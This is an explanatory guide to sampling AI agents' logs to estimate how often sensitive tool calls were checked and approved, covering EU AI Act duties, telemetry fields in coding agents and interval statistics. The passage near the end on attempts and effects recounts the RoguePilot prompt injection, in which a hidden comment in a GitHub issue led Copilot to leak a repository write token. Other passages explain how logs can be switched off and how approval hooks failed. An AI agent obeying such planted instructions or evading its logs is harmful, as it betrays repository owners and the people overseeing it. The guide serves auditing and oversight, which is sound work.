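# Sampling AI agent records to report sensitive tool use and human approvals

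## Background: agents, their execution records and the duty to keep them

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a mail client or a payment system. A tool call is one request by the agent to run one tool with given arguments, such as the amount of a payment and the account to send it to. The harness, which is the software around the agent, runs the tool, returns the result and usually writes the log.

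Organisations make statements about their agents in procurement answers, system documentation and incident reports. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives typical examples, such as that a person approves every external email or that every action leaves a log entry. To measure how often such a statement holds, somebody has to check the agents' records. A busy agent produces more records than anyone will read, so the figure often has to come from a sample.

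### One payment and the records it leaves

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its invoices. The firm and its figures, here and below, are invented. Its policy treats every payment as sensitive. A person in finance must approve any payment above €5,000 before it goes out. Smaller payments to known suppliers need only a standing permission, which is an approval that someone gave once and that covers later calls of the same kind. One morning a clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice for €8,400.

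| Step | Record that the step leaves | Writer of the record |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk makes the request | Run number, time, clerk's account, model version | Harness |
| The agent reads the invoice | Tool call "read file", file path, start and end time, text of the invoice | Harness |
| The agent looks up the supplier | Tool call "find supplier", supplier's name, bank account in the result | Harness |
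| The agent calls the payment tool | Tool call "send payment", €8,400, account number, call number 4417 | Harness |
| A rule checks the amount | Rule and version, call number 4417, result "needs a person" | Policy software |
| The finance manager approves | Manager's account, time, call number 4417, amount and payee on the screen | Approval system |
| The payment goes out | Result "accepted" and time; separately, the transfer on the bank statement | Harness; bank |

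Engineers call the record of a whole run a trace, and each timed step within it a span. Both are telemetry, the records that software sends out about its own operation while it runs.

The rule check and the manager's click have separate rows because they are separate events. A control check is the evaluation of a rule, filter or permission before a tool call runs. The manager's click is an approval, which is a recorded decision to let the call proceed. The check's record would be the same if the manager had never clicked and a software fault had let the payment through, so a log containing only the check cannot show that anybody approved the payment.

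The call number matters as much as the click because, without it, a reviewer knows only that the manager approved something that morning and has to guess that it was this payment. If the invoice had been for €800, no person would have looked at the payment, and the approval row would have held a reference to a standing permission given earlier, perhaps last spring. Some logs may record only the word "approved" in both cases.

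The bank statement is an independent record, meaning a record of the same action from a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls. It would exist even if the harness had logged nothing, so it is the natural way to test coverage, the share of agents' actions that left a record available for sampling.

### Deciding which calls are sensitive

A sensitive tool call is one that the organisation's policy singles out because of what it could do. Most policies can start with calls that cannot be undone, move money, send something outside the organisation, change who has access to what, or read personal data. One call can fit several of these descriptions. Even a call that looks harmless, such as the wholesaler's supplier lookup, can be sensitive, because a sole trader's bank details are personal data.

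A list of tool names is enough to identify sensitive actions when each tool does one thing, like "send payment", but the same email tool can send a lunch invitation to a colleague and a contract to a newspaper. The policy in Zhao's worked example therefore covers emails with an attachment to an address outside the firm. This condition depends on the arguments of the call, so a reviewer can apply it afterwards only if the log includes them. Zhao finds that a current draft internet standard for agent authorisation requires a log field for the action requested but none for arguments such as the recipient.

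A shell is the extreme case, because an agent can use it to list a folder, delete it, upload it to an outside server, change its permissions or query the customer database. A log of tool names would record all five actions as "shell". Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), a security vendor's field test of coding agents, illustrates this with a span recorded from OpenAI's Codex. If the harmless test command were replaced with one that deletes an object from a company's live storage, the span would keep the same structure, attributes and success flag, and only the command text would differ. Sometimes even the text doesn't show what the agent did, because the effect of a command such as "run cleanup script" depends on what the script contained that day.

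An organisation can respond by treating every shell call as sensitive unless the command is on a short list of safe ones. This is cautious, but it increases the number of calls classed as sensitive and, if each needs human approval, the number of prompts people must answer.

### Three measures

With a definition of "sensitive" in hand, three fractions answer the usual questions:

- **Sensitive share:** sensitive calls ÷ all tool calls.
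- **Check rate:** sensitive calls with a recorded control check ÷ sensitive calls.
- **Approval rate:** sensitive calls with the required approval on record ÷ sensitive calls.

"Required" means the kind of approval that the policy demands for that call. A standing permission does not count for the €8,400 payment.

Suppose the wholesaler's agents made 20,000 tool calls last month that went ahead, and 500 of them were sensitive. Of those 500, 480 have a control check on record and 450 have the required approval on record. The sensitive share is 2.5%, the check rate is 96% and the approval rate is 90%. Dividing the 450 approvals by the 480 checked calls would raise the approval rate to nearly 94%, but only by leaving out the 20 sensitive calls where the control never ran.

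Of the 50 calls without an approval on record, perhaps 30 clearly ran without one, while the approval system's records for the other 20 were lost in a server move. Those 20 are undetermined, because nobody can tell from the surviving records whether they met the policy. The share of calls that met the policy is then between 90% and 94%. The firm should count calls that the manager refused separately, since they have no approval because the control worked. It did so here by starting from calls that went ahead.

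The approval rate also depends on how the firm defines "sensitive". If the firm decides that 1,000 supplier lookups a month are sensitive too, and a standing permission covers all of them, the rate rises from 90% to almost 97% (1,450 of 1,500), even though no more payments have an approval than before. The rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the policy behind it.

### Keeping a sample and examining a sample

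"We sample our agent logs" can mean that the organisation keeps only some of the records and discards the rest, or that it keeps all of them and has reviewers examine some.

The practice of keeping only a sample of traces comes from performance engineering. According to Kovrr, Dapper, the tracing system that Google described in 2010, kept one trace in 1,024. That is enough to find a slow server, because the slowness recurs and a later trace will catch it. But a missing approval may happen only once, and a sample that small would probably miss it. If each of the wholesaler's 500 monthly payments had its own run, Dapper's rate would keep the record of about one payment every two months.

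The reasons for discarding records are volume, cost and privacy. In Kovrr's test, Codex produced 2.7 megabytes of telemetry for a four-step task. At that rate, 10,000 runs a month would produce 27 gigabytes, which is little to store, but a million runs a day would produce 2.7 terabytes a day, and volume and cost would start to matter. Logging can also slow the system down and increase its footprint, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging that the European standards bodies circulated. The draft gives privacy as a reason to limit what a log contains and how long it is kept. An agent's log can hold whole invoices, emails and customer records, so privacy matters even where storage is cheap.

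Examining a sample mainly saves reviewers time. At six minutes each, reading all 500 payment records takes 50 hours, while reading 60 takes six. Sampling also exposes fewer private documents to fewer people. If reviewers find something odd in the 60, they can read more from the archive, as long as the other records have been kept.

Statistical estimates from a sample depend on each record's inclusion probability, the chance that the record enters the sample. If a reviewer draws 60 records at random from a complete archive of 500, that probability is 12% for each record. If an earlier filter has already removed some records, the probability also depends on the filter. For instance, the draft logging standard allows more frequent logging during a cyberattack. Such a log over-represents the attack, so an ordinary average computed from it will be skewed toward the attack period.

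A sensible compromise is to keep every record of a sensitive call and only a sample of the rest. Its weakness is that the harness must identify sensitive calls when it logs them. If the policy changes later, nobody can reclassify calls whose records have already been discarded.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems. Roughly, these are stand-alone systems in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Annex III areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably fall into neither group, so the wholesaler would keep its records because of its own policy, its contracts or its bookkeeping obligations. An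 employer whose agent scores staff for promotion would have to check carefully whether the Act applies.

*Article 12* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that can automatically record events over their lifetime. These are events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These include the identity of the people who verified a result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not list tool calls, control checks or approvals.

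*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, override that output and stop the system. The article requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, with an exception for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. It sets no general approval rate. An organisation that obtains 90% of the approvals its own policy requires has broken that policy in some cases, which may or may not breach the Act. Even at 100%, it could fail Article 14 if its approvers do not understand what they approve.

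Paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to keep the logs that the system automatically generates, so far as those logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, above all data protection law, sets a different period. Article 19 places a parallel duty on providers. The limit to logs under the deployer's control matters for agents that run as a hosted service, because the vendor may hold most of the log.

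None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", kept the wording of these four articles but moved their application dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly after that date, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission may also limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not Article 26, where product law protects people equally well.

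The four articles do not mention sampling. Article 12 leaves some room for selective logging because it refers to relevant events rather than all events. Article 26(6) leaves less room because it covers the logs that the system generated. A deployer that deletes nine-tenths of those logs after a week would seem to be in breach, even if it chose the remaining tenth at random. Keeping all the logs and examining only a sample does not raise this problem. This interpretation is based on the wording and is not settled law. A firm that deletes logs at the six-month minimum and draws its sample in December has nothing left from the spring, so it needs to sample every month or quarter to produce an annual figure.

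The Act also does not specify which records would show whether a statement about approvals is true, as Zhao points out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient under Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work, since many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. Official guidance does not yet settle which records are needed. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide that lists what a log record can contain, from timestamps and model version to user authorisation. The list has no separate entry for a person's approval of an action, but the guide allows a record to include whatever else it needs to serve as evidence.

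### The logging standards

The detail should eventually come from technical standards, mainly ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. Under the November 2025 draft, the choice of which events to log is based on risk, and human oversight is one of three categories of trigger, alongside operation and automated monitoring. The draft also requires the system's documentation to justify the choice of events and to recommend how often to log them. If the final text keeps this requirement, it will help people who sample the records, because someone will have to write down how the logged events were chosen.

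The standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The project entry from DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*), already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish that version in June 2027. A companion standard written specifically for the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. On this timetable, organisations would have about six months between publication and the first deadline, but following a European standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

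ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI, is already in force and includes a control on recording event logs (A.6.2.8). The standard binds only organisations that adopt it, by choice or because a customer insists, although Kovrr calls the control mandatory. It is also not limited to high-risk systems. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), describes it as suitable for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, which would include a wholesaler with an agent that pays invoices.

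## Product documentation and a field test: what the records say about tools, checks and approvals

The EU AI Act and the draft logging standard do not specify most of a log's contents, so in practice the maker of the harness chooses the fields. Several makers export their records through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for telemetry. Anyone computing an approval rate from these records needs to know which field holds the decision and what each of its values means in that product.

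### OpenTelemetry and its names for AI

OpenTelemetry has three kinds of record, which its developers call signals: traces, metrics and logs. In a trace, the spans for single steps sit inside a longer span for the whole run. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as payments per hour. A log is a series of time-stamped records of single events, each with named values called attributes.

Metrics are of little use for checking approvals, because a count of 450 approvals doesn't show which calls were approved. The sample has to come from logs or traces, and products differ in which of these they use to record approval decisions. According to Kovrr, most collection systems gather traces by default, but several coding agents put security-relevant material in their logs. An organisation that collects only traces from such an agent may have no approval records to sample, even though the harness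 produced them.

The project also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for attributes. If two products store a tool's name under `gen_ai.tool.name`, one query works on both. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the registry page for these names, listed 50 current attributes in late November 2026. Seven concern tools: the name, type and description of a tool, the list of tools available, and the identifier, arguments and result of a call. The page listed no attribute for an approval, a permission or the person who made the decision.

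The registry page marks all 50 as moved to a separate repository. Kovrr reviewed that repository in August 2026, when the repository held 63 AI attributes and four for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting tools to a model. Kovrr found nothing for approval, decision, consent or permission there either. A proposal to add agent concepts such as tasks, actions and teams had been open since August 2025, with no draft change attached.

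The names that OpenTelemetry has defined may still change. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* marks the span for creating an agent as "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the AI conventions had no official release by 21 August 2026. Kovrr counted 80 changes to the repository in 60 days. When a name changes, a query that uses the old name finds fewer records without raising an error, so a software update alone can lower a measured rate.

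### The decision event in Claude Code

There is no standard field for approvals, so each product names them differently. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference page for the telemetry of the coding agent Claude Code, describes them in unusual detail. Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event when a tool call is accepted or rejected. The event contains the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. After the tool runs, Claude Code logs a `tool_result` event with the same identifier, a success flag and the source of the decision. A rejected call has no result event. A reviewer who wants the approval rate for calls that ran can start from the result events and look up the decision for each, as long as the sample includes both events for each call.

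Anthropic lists six sources:

- `config`: Claude Code decided without prompting anyone. The reason could be a project setting, the user's own allow or deny rule, the organisation's policy, a command-line option, the permission mode, a grant from earlier in the session, or a tool that counts as inherently safe. The event doesn't identify which of these applied.
- `hook`: a hook returned the decision. A hook is code that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as before each tool call.
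- `user_permanent`: the user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which also saves a rule for later calls.
- `user_temporary`: the user chose "Yes" for this call or, for reading and editing files, allowed such calls for the rest of the session.
- `user_reject`: the user chose "No".
- `user_abort`: the user dismissed the prompt without answering.

The meaning of the user values depends on how the session runs. In an interactive session, where someone sits at a terminal, `user_permanent` appears only on the call for which the user answered the prompt. Later calls under the saved rule have the source `config`. In a non-interactive session, or one that runs through the Agent SDK (Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into other software), the later calls also have the source `user_permanent`. One approval could therefore produce forty such records, and a reviewer who counted each as a separate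 human approval would overcount by 39.

| Recorded decision | Interactive session | Non-interactive or SDK session |
|---|---|---|
| `user_temporary`, accept | A person approved this call | A person approved this call, or an earlier answer covered it |
| `user_permanent`, accept | A person approved this call and created a standing permission | A person approved this call, or a standing permission covered it |
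| `config`, accept | A rule, the permission mode, a built-in default or a standing permission allowed it | A rule, the permission mode or a built-in default allowed it |
| `hook`, accept | Software decided | Software decided |
| `user_reject` | A person refused this call | A person refused this call, or a saved rule did |
| `user_abort` | A person closed the prompt | A person closed the prompt, or someone interrupted the turn |
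| `config` or `hook`, reject | A rule or software refused it; with `config`, the prompt may have failed | The same |
| No decision event | Nothing on record: undetermined | Nothing on record: undetermined |

In SDK sessions, the permission request can go to a callback, a function in the application that hosts the agent. A reviewer has to ask the application's developers whether that function showed the request to a person.

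Suppose the wholesaler's developers ran 200 sensitive shell commands in interactive sessions last month (these figures are invented). Of these, 70 have one of the two approving user values, 120 have `config` and 10 have `hook`. If the policy requires a person to approve each command, the approval rate is 35%. If a standing permission is enough, the rate is between 35% and 95%, because a standing permission covered an unknown number of the 120 `config` commands.

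Other records can narrow that range. Claude Code logs an event when the permission mode changes, for example to "bypassPermissions", so a reviewer can see which commands ran after the change. But a session that starts in that mode and stays in it produces no such event. Dated copies of the settings files also help, because a reviewer can compare each command with the rules in force that day.

Claude Code's tracing, a beta feature that is off by default, also records how long a tool call waited for a decision. The wait is recorded in a span named `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`, along with the decision and its source. The source has the same possible values as in the decision event, so the span's name alone does not prove that anybody saw a prompt. A wait of a few milliseconds would be strong evidence that nobody read one. A long wait is weaker evidence that somebody did, since the user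 may have been away, and it does not show how carefully they read.

The decision event also has no separate field for the approver. It records the session's account attributes, which are usually enough to identify the approver when the same developer starts the run and answers the prompts. In the wholesaler's case, a clerk starts the run and a manager approves the payment, so the account attributes would identify the clerk. They are even less useful in Claude Tag, the version that works in Slack channels, because the agent runs under an identity shared by the whole organisation. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user attributes there to identify who gave the agent its task. Where the policy names a particular approver, the evidence has to come from a separate approval system.

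Some older Claude Code records have no decision event because non-interactive and SDK sessions did not emit `tool_decision` (issue 26059 in the Claude Code repository). Anthropic lists the fault as fixed in version 2.1.47, released on 18 February 2026. A missing event from an earlier automated session therefore does not show that the call lacked approval, and the reviewer should count the call as undetermined unless another record shows whether it was approved. People are also least likely to be watching these sessions, so leaving them out of the sample would probably raise the reported approval rate.

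### Missing content and switched-off logs

The three measures depend on knowing which calls were sensitive, and Claude Code's default settings make this difficult. Telemetry is off until someone turns it on, and even then it leaves out the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls by default. The record of a shell call therefore shows that the shell ran, but not which command it ran. For any tool on an MCP server that the customer has set up, the decision event records the name as "mcp_tool". If the wholesaler connected its payment system and its calendar this way, a payment of €8,400 and a search for a free meeting room would both appear in the log as "mcp_tool".

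A setting named `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds the real names and the arguments. Claude Code cuts individual argument values at 512 characters and the whole set at roughly 4,000, so a long shell command can lose the part that made it sensitive. Since version 2.1.268, spans also include the first program in a shell command, such as "git" or "npm", if it is on a fixed list, but not the rest of the command. This reveals less private material, but the program name alone doesn't show whether a command checked the state of a code repository or overwrote its history, because both can begin with "git".

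When the details are recorded, the arguments in a call's decision event may differ from those in its result event. This can be legitimate, because the permission decision can rewrite the arguments before the tool runs. For a payment, a reviewer would want both versions and some evidence of which amount the manager saw.

Administrators can lock part of this set-up through managed settings, which developers cannot override. If the administrator sets the address of the server that collects the records, Claude Code removes conflicting addresses that a developer has set. Administrators have to lock the on-off switch for each signal separately. Otherwise, a developer or a settings file in a code repository can turn off the logs, even if their destination is locked. The managed settings on employees' laptops don't apply to cloud sessions, which need their own telemetry settings.

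Each of these gaps lowers coverage without leaving an obvious sign. Kovrr notes that an agent with its telemetry switched off looks the same as an agent that nobody used that week, and recommends an alert for when the records stop arriving. The gap can also be accidental. If an organisation uses a script to supply the login details for its collection server, the server receives nothing while the script is failing. Before sampling, it makes sense to compare the list of people who have the agent installed with the accounts that appear in the records. Locks also don't settle whether anyone should trust a log that the agent's own harness writes.

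### Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot

Kovrr's field test is the most direct comparison of what these products record. Kovrr connected five coding agents to a collection server: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The agents carried out the same task across six sessions. Kovrr sells a platform that joins agents' telemetry to other records, so it has a commercial interest in finding that telemetry alone is insufficient. But its findings about field names are easy to check by running the same products.

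The share of span attributes that used the standard AI names ranged from 5% to 100% across the agents. Even the number of input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) appeared as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` in one product and `input_tokens` in another. Four of the five agents recorded approvals, each in its own vocabulary. The fifth, Copilot CLI, followed the standard names most closely but recorded no approvals. An organisation that kept only standard attributes would therefore have discarded every approval in the test.

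Of the four, Gemini CLI recorded approvals in the most detail, with separate values for those a person gave and those the software granted automatically. Codex recorded the full shell command and all its output, which makes it easier to decide whether a call was sensitive. According to Kovrr, an organisation cannot attribute actions recorded by Gemini CLI or Copilot to anyone until it has built its own mapping between the identifiers in the telemetry and its staff.

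GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*, which covers all Copilot clients, does describe one event that records a human decision, namely whether a user accepted or rejected an edit by the agent. Kovrr's finding concerned only the command-line client, so the two accounts can both be right. A policy on payments, deletions or outgoing email still needs a record of permission for the tool call, because accepting an edit only approves changed code. Copilot's telemetry also omits prompts, responses and tool arguments by default, and large customers can enforce telemetry settings that users cannot override.

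Documentation can also be wrong about what a product records. Kovrr checked two documented behaviours and found exceptions to both. Copilot CLI was supposed to stop exporting if the connection was unencrypted, but it sent 407 kilobytes, including prompt content, and logged no warning. Claude Cowork was supposed to include prompts by default, but one version of the client included them and another removed them under the same administrator settings. Kovrr did not test the administrator locks, so the evidence for those is still the vendors' own description.

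The test ran one task in six sessions, which is enough to establish which fields exist but not how often they are missing in a month of ordinary work. None of the agents was trying to avoid the log. An organisation can run a more useful version in an afternoon. Somebody approves one call once, approves another permanently, refuses a third, closes a prompt without answering and lets a rule handle the rest, then checks what reached the server. Repeating this after each major update would catch most changes in the log's vocabulary.

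### Four facts about a control check

Organisations have to report both approvals and whether their controls ran. "The control was in place" can refer to any of four facts, each of which leaves a different record. The table illustrates these with the wholesaler's rule on large payments, assuming the firm had built it as a hook in Claude Code.

| Fact | In the wholesaler's case | Record in Claude Code |
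|---|---|---|
| Configured | The settings contain the rule | `hook_registered`, once per hook when a session starts |
| Evaluated | The rule ran on this payment | `hook_execution_complete`, when the hooks for an event have finished |
| Verdict | The result was "block until a person approves" | The number of hooks that returned a blocking decision |
| Verdict obeyed | The payment did not go out on that attempt | A rejection in `tool_decision` and no `tool_result` |

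Calculating the check rate requires knowing whether each check ran. A settings file shows only that a check was configured, and a configured check may not run. In the same release that repaired the missing decision events, Anthropic fixed a fault that had made hooks fail silently on Windows. Version 2.1.89, from 1 April 2026, fixed another fault, in which a hook limited to certain commands did not run when those commands were part of a longer one. For example, a filter for "git push" did not match "ls && git push". A reviewer could not have found either fault by reading the configuration.

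A blocking verdict also does not always stop the call. Version 2.1.90 fixed a bug where a hook's blocking verdict failed to block the tool if it was returned in a particular format. Version 2.1.77 fixed one where a hook's "allow" overrode rules that denied the call, including rules set by the organisation. Version 2.1.74 fixed one where users' own allow rules overrode the organisation's instruction to ask first. The release notes don't give the number of affected calls, which may have been small. These bugs are a good reason to look for calls that have both a blocking verdict and a result event, which should never occur together.

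A hook can also run without producing a decision. Claude Code keeps a separate count of hooks that fail without blocking, and a call can go ahead after such a failure. A strict reviewer would not count that call as checked. In its release notes for 3 November, Anthropic (2026) describes a new Agent SDK option that blocks the action when a hook callback fails.

Joining these records to individual calls takes some work because the documented fields of `hook_execution_complete` don't include the tool call's identifier. Claude Code does pass the identifier to the hook, so the simplest solution is for the hook to write its own line for every call, with the identifier, the verdict and the version of the rule.

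"Every call" matters here because many security tools log only refusals, which are what a security team wants to read. Suppose the wholesaler's rule refused 12 payments last month and 500 went out. The refusal log would have 12 lines whether the rule ran on all 512 requests or ran on only those 12 and then crashed. The check rate for the 500 payments that went out could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. Sampling the refusal log can't narrow that range, because the log doesn't record checks that a payment passed.

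Each record should include the policy version because reviewers need to judge an action by the rule in force at the time. If the wholesaler lowered its threshold from €10,000 to €5,000 on 15 March, a payment of €8,400 without a manager's approval would comply on 10 March but break the policy on 20 March. A reviewer who applied today's rule to the whole year would report violations that never happened. Claude Code's decision event has no documented field for the policy version, but administrators can add custom attributes to every event. Anthropic suggests using these for team names and cost centres, and they should work equally well for a version number, as long as someone updates it whenever the policy changes.

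The version of the product matters for the same reason. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded a failed permission prompt as `user_reject`, as if a person had refused. It now records it as `config`. On 9 November 2026, it stopped asking for permission when "mods", a kind of add-on, call tools themselves, even if the user has set a rule requiring it to ask. The same release left two built-in hooks out of the hook counts for shell calls in non-interactive sessions. An annual figure that spans such changes mixes different definitions, so a reviewer should at least compute the rate separately before and after each change.

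### An attempt and its effect

Even a complete record of a tool call, including its check and approval, is a record of what the agent tried to do. The harness can record the request it sent and the response it received. It usually can't verify whether the account had permission, whether the object existed or whether anything changed, because another system determines those things.

For the wholesaler, the result "accepted" means only that the bank's interface took the request. The bank may still reject the transfer an hour later because the account is short of money. The opposite error is more expensive. If the connection drops after the bank has made the transfer, the harness logs a failure and the agent pays the invoice again. A firm should therefore keep calls flagged as failures in its list of sensitive calls.

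Kovrr describes a real case in which a harmful action left a harmless-looking record. In February 2026 the security company Orca Security disclosed an attack it called RoguePilot. An attacker put an instruction in a GitHub issue, inside a comment that human readers would not see. GitHub Copilot followed it, opened a prepared set of code changes and leaked an access token that allowed writing to the whole repository. According to Kovrr, Copilot's span for that step contained a tool call with the status "completed", as it would for any other set of changes, and the theft was visible only in what happened afterwards.

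Evidence of the effect has to come from an independent record, such as the wholesaler's bank statement. For cloud systems, that record is an audit log written by the cloud provider, such as Amazon's CloudTrail. CloudTrail records every management event and whether Amazon's systems authorised the action. Reading a single stored file is a different type of event, which CloudTrail records only if the customer has turned that on and pays for it. For code, the independent record is the repository's history. With tool details switched on, recent versions of Claude Code log the identifier of each commit (a saved set of changes) that the agent makes through the shell, so a reviewer can look up the commit.

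A reviewer can compare the agent's log with the cloud log only where both exist. If the agent's log goes back six months and the cloud log 90 days, the comparison can cover only the last 90 days. If several agents share one account, the cloud log can narrow an action down only to that group, and the reviewer should report the group instead of guessing which agent acted.

How much this matters depends on what the organisation wants to claim. "A manager approved 90% of large payments before the agent sent them" is about whether the agent had permission for the payments it attempted, and the agent's log and the approval system can together support it. "No large payment left the company without approval" is about the payments that actually went out, so the reviewer has to start from the bank statement and look for an approval for each transfer.

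## Statistical theory: drawing the sample, estimating the rates and reading a clean result

Once an organisation knows which fields hold its approvals, it has to choose which records to read and work out how far its estimate could be from the truth. The examples below use another invented company, much larger than the wholesaler. Its agents made 2,000,000 tool calls last month, of which 20,000, or 1%, were sensitive under its policy. Of those, 18,000 had the required approval, so the true approval rate is 90%. The reviewers don't know this rate and have to estimate it.

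### Calls, runs or agents

A reviewer can sample and count single calls, whole runs or agents, and the result depends on which unit they choose. Suppose the 20,000 sensitive calls came from 2,000 runs of ten calls each, and 2,000 of the calls were unapproved, so the approval rate per call is 90%. If a wrong setting switched approvals off for entire runs, the unapproved calls could all come from 200 runs, and the other 90% of runs would be fully approved. If every run instead had exactly one unapproved call, no run would be fully approved.

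How often a person approves is normally measured per call, but a customer who cares whether whole jobs went through properly needs the rate per run. Counting by agent helps to find out whether a problem is widespread or comes from one badly configured agent, but busy agents dominate a random sample of calls. A random sample of 600 of the 20,000 calls would miss an agent with ten sensitive calls a month about three times in four. To compare agents, the reviewers should draw a separate sample from each.

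### Drawing from all calls or from the sensitive ones

In a simple random sample, every possible set of records of the chosen size is equally likely to be drawn, so every record has the same chance of selection. The usual method is to give each record a random number and take the records with the lowest numbers. Saving the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, lets somebody else repeat the draw later. The most recent records, or the first ones a dashboard displays, are not a random sample.

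If the reviewers draw 2,000 calls from all 2,000,000, only about 20 will be sensitive. If 18 of those 20 have an approval, the estimated approval rate is 90%, but one more or one fewer approval would change it by five percentage points.

Filtering for sensitive calls first and sampling from those is much more efficient. A sample of 600 from the 20,000 sensitive calls has an inclusion probability of 3%. If 540 have an approval, the estimate is again 90%, but it is based on 30 times as many sensitive calls, and the reviewers read fewer records.

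This only works if the log identifies sensitive calls, which Claude Code's default settings often prevent. Sensitive calls that the filter misses cannot be selected, so the broad sample is still useful for estimating how many sensitive calls there were. Finding 20 sensitive calls in a broad sample of 2,000 gives an estimated share of 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.65% to 1.54%, or 13,000 to 31,000 calls.

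Stratified sampling divides the records into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number from each. Suppose 2,000 of the company's sensitive calls are payments. A simple random sample of 600 would contain about 60 payments, and if 54 had an approval, the interval for payments alone would be 79.9% to 95.3%. If the reviewers instead draw 200 payments and 400 other calls, and 180 of the payments have an approval, the interval for payments narrows to between 85.1% and 93.4%. When they combine the groups, they have to count each sampled payment as ten calls and each other sampled call as 45, because payments are over-represented in the sample.

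### Calculating the interval

The Wilson interval is a good default for a rate from a simple random sample. It needs the sample size n, the observed rate p and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

- centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 18 approvals in 20 calls, the steps are:

1. z² is 3.84, so z²/n is 0.192 and the divisor is 1.192.
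2. The centre is (0.9 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.836.
3. Under the square root, 0.0045 + 0.0024 = 0.0069, and the root is 0.083.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.083 ÷ 1.192 = 0.137.
5. The interval is 69.9% to 97.2%.

For 540 approvals in 600 calls, the same steps give a 95% interval of 87.3% to 92.2%. The "95%" means that if many reviewers each drew their own random sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

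The textbook alternative is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. For 18 in 20, this formula gives 76.9% to 103.1%, and for 20 in 20 it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tests such intervals on language model evaluations, whose results are also yes or no. In one example with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper describes two alternatives, the Wilson interval and the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives 68.3% to 98.8% for 18 in 20.

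The interval's width depends on the number of calls in the sample and hardly at all on the number in the archive. A random sample of 600 calls would give nearly the same interval from 20,000 sensitive calls or from 20 million, and halving its width would take about four times as many calls. Archive size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the archive. If the wholesaler's reviewers read 250 of its 500 payments, the interval would be about 30% narrower than the formula gives.

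Small changes between months are often noise. If next month's random sample of 600 gives 87% instead of 90%, the three-point drop is within its margin of error of ±3.6 points. The company shouldn't report a decline or look for its cause on that evidence.

### Sampling whole runs

Reviewers often prefer to read whole runs because a call is easier to understand after reading what came before it. But calls in the same run tend to have the same result, since a permission mode or a standing permission can cover an entire session. After reading one call, the reviewer can often guess the results for those that follow.

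The design effect measures how much information this costs. For runs of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of sensitive calls per run and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two calls in the same run. If ρ is 0, the calls in a run are no more alike than calls from different runs. If ρ is 1, all calls in a run have the same outcome and the other nine add nothing.

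With ten sensitive calls per run and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Sixty runs contain 600 sensitive calls, but they provide only as much information as about 109 calls drawn separately (600 ÷ 5.5). For a 90% rate, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 87.3–92.2% with 600 calls and about 83–94% with 109, so using 600 would overstate the precision.

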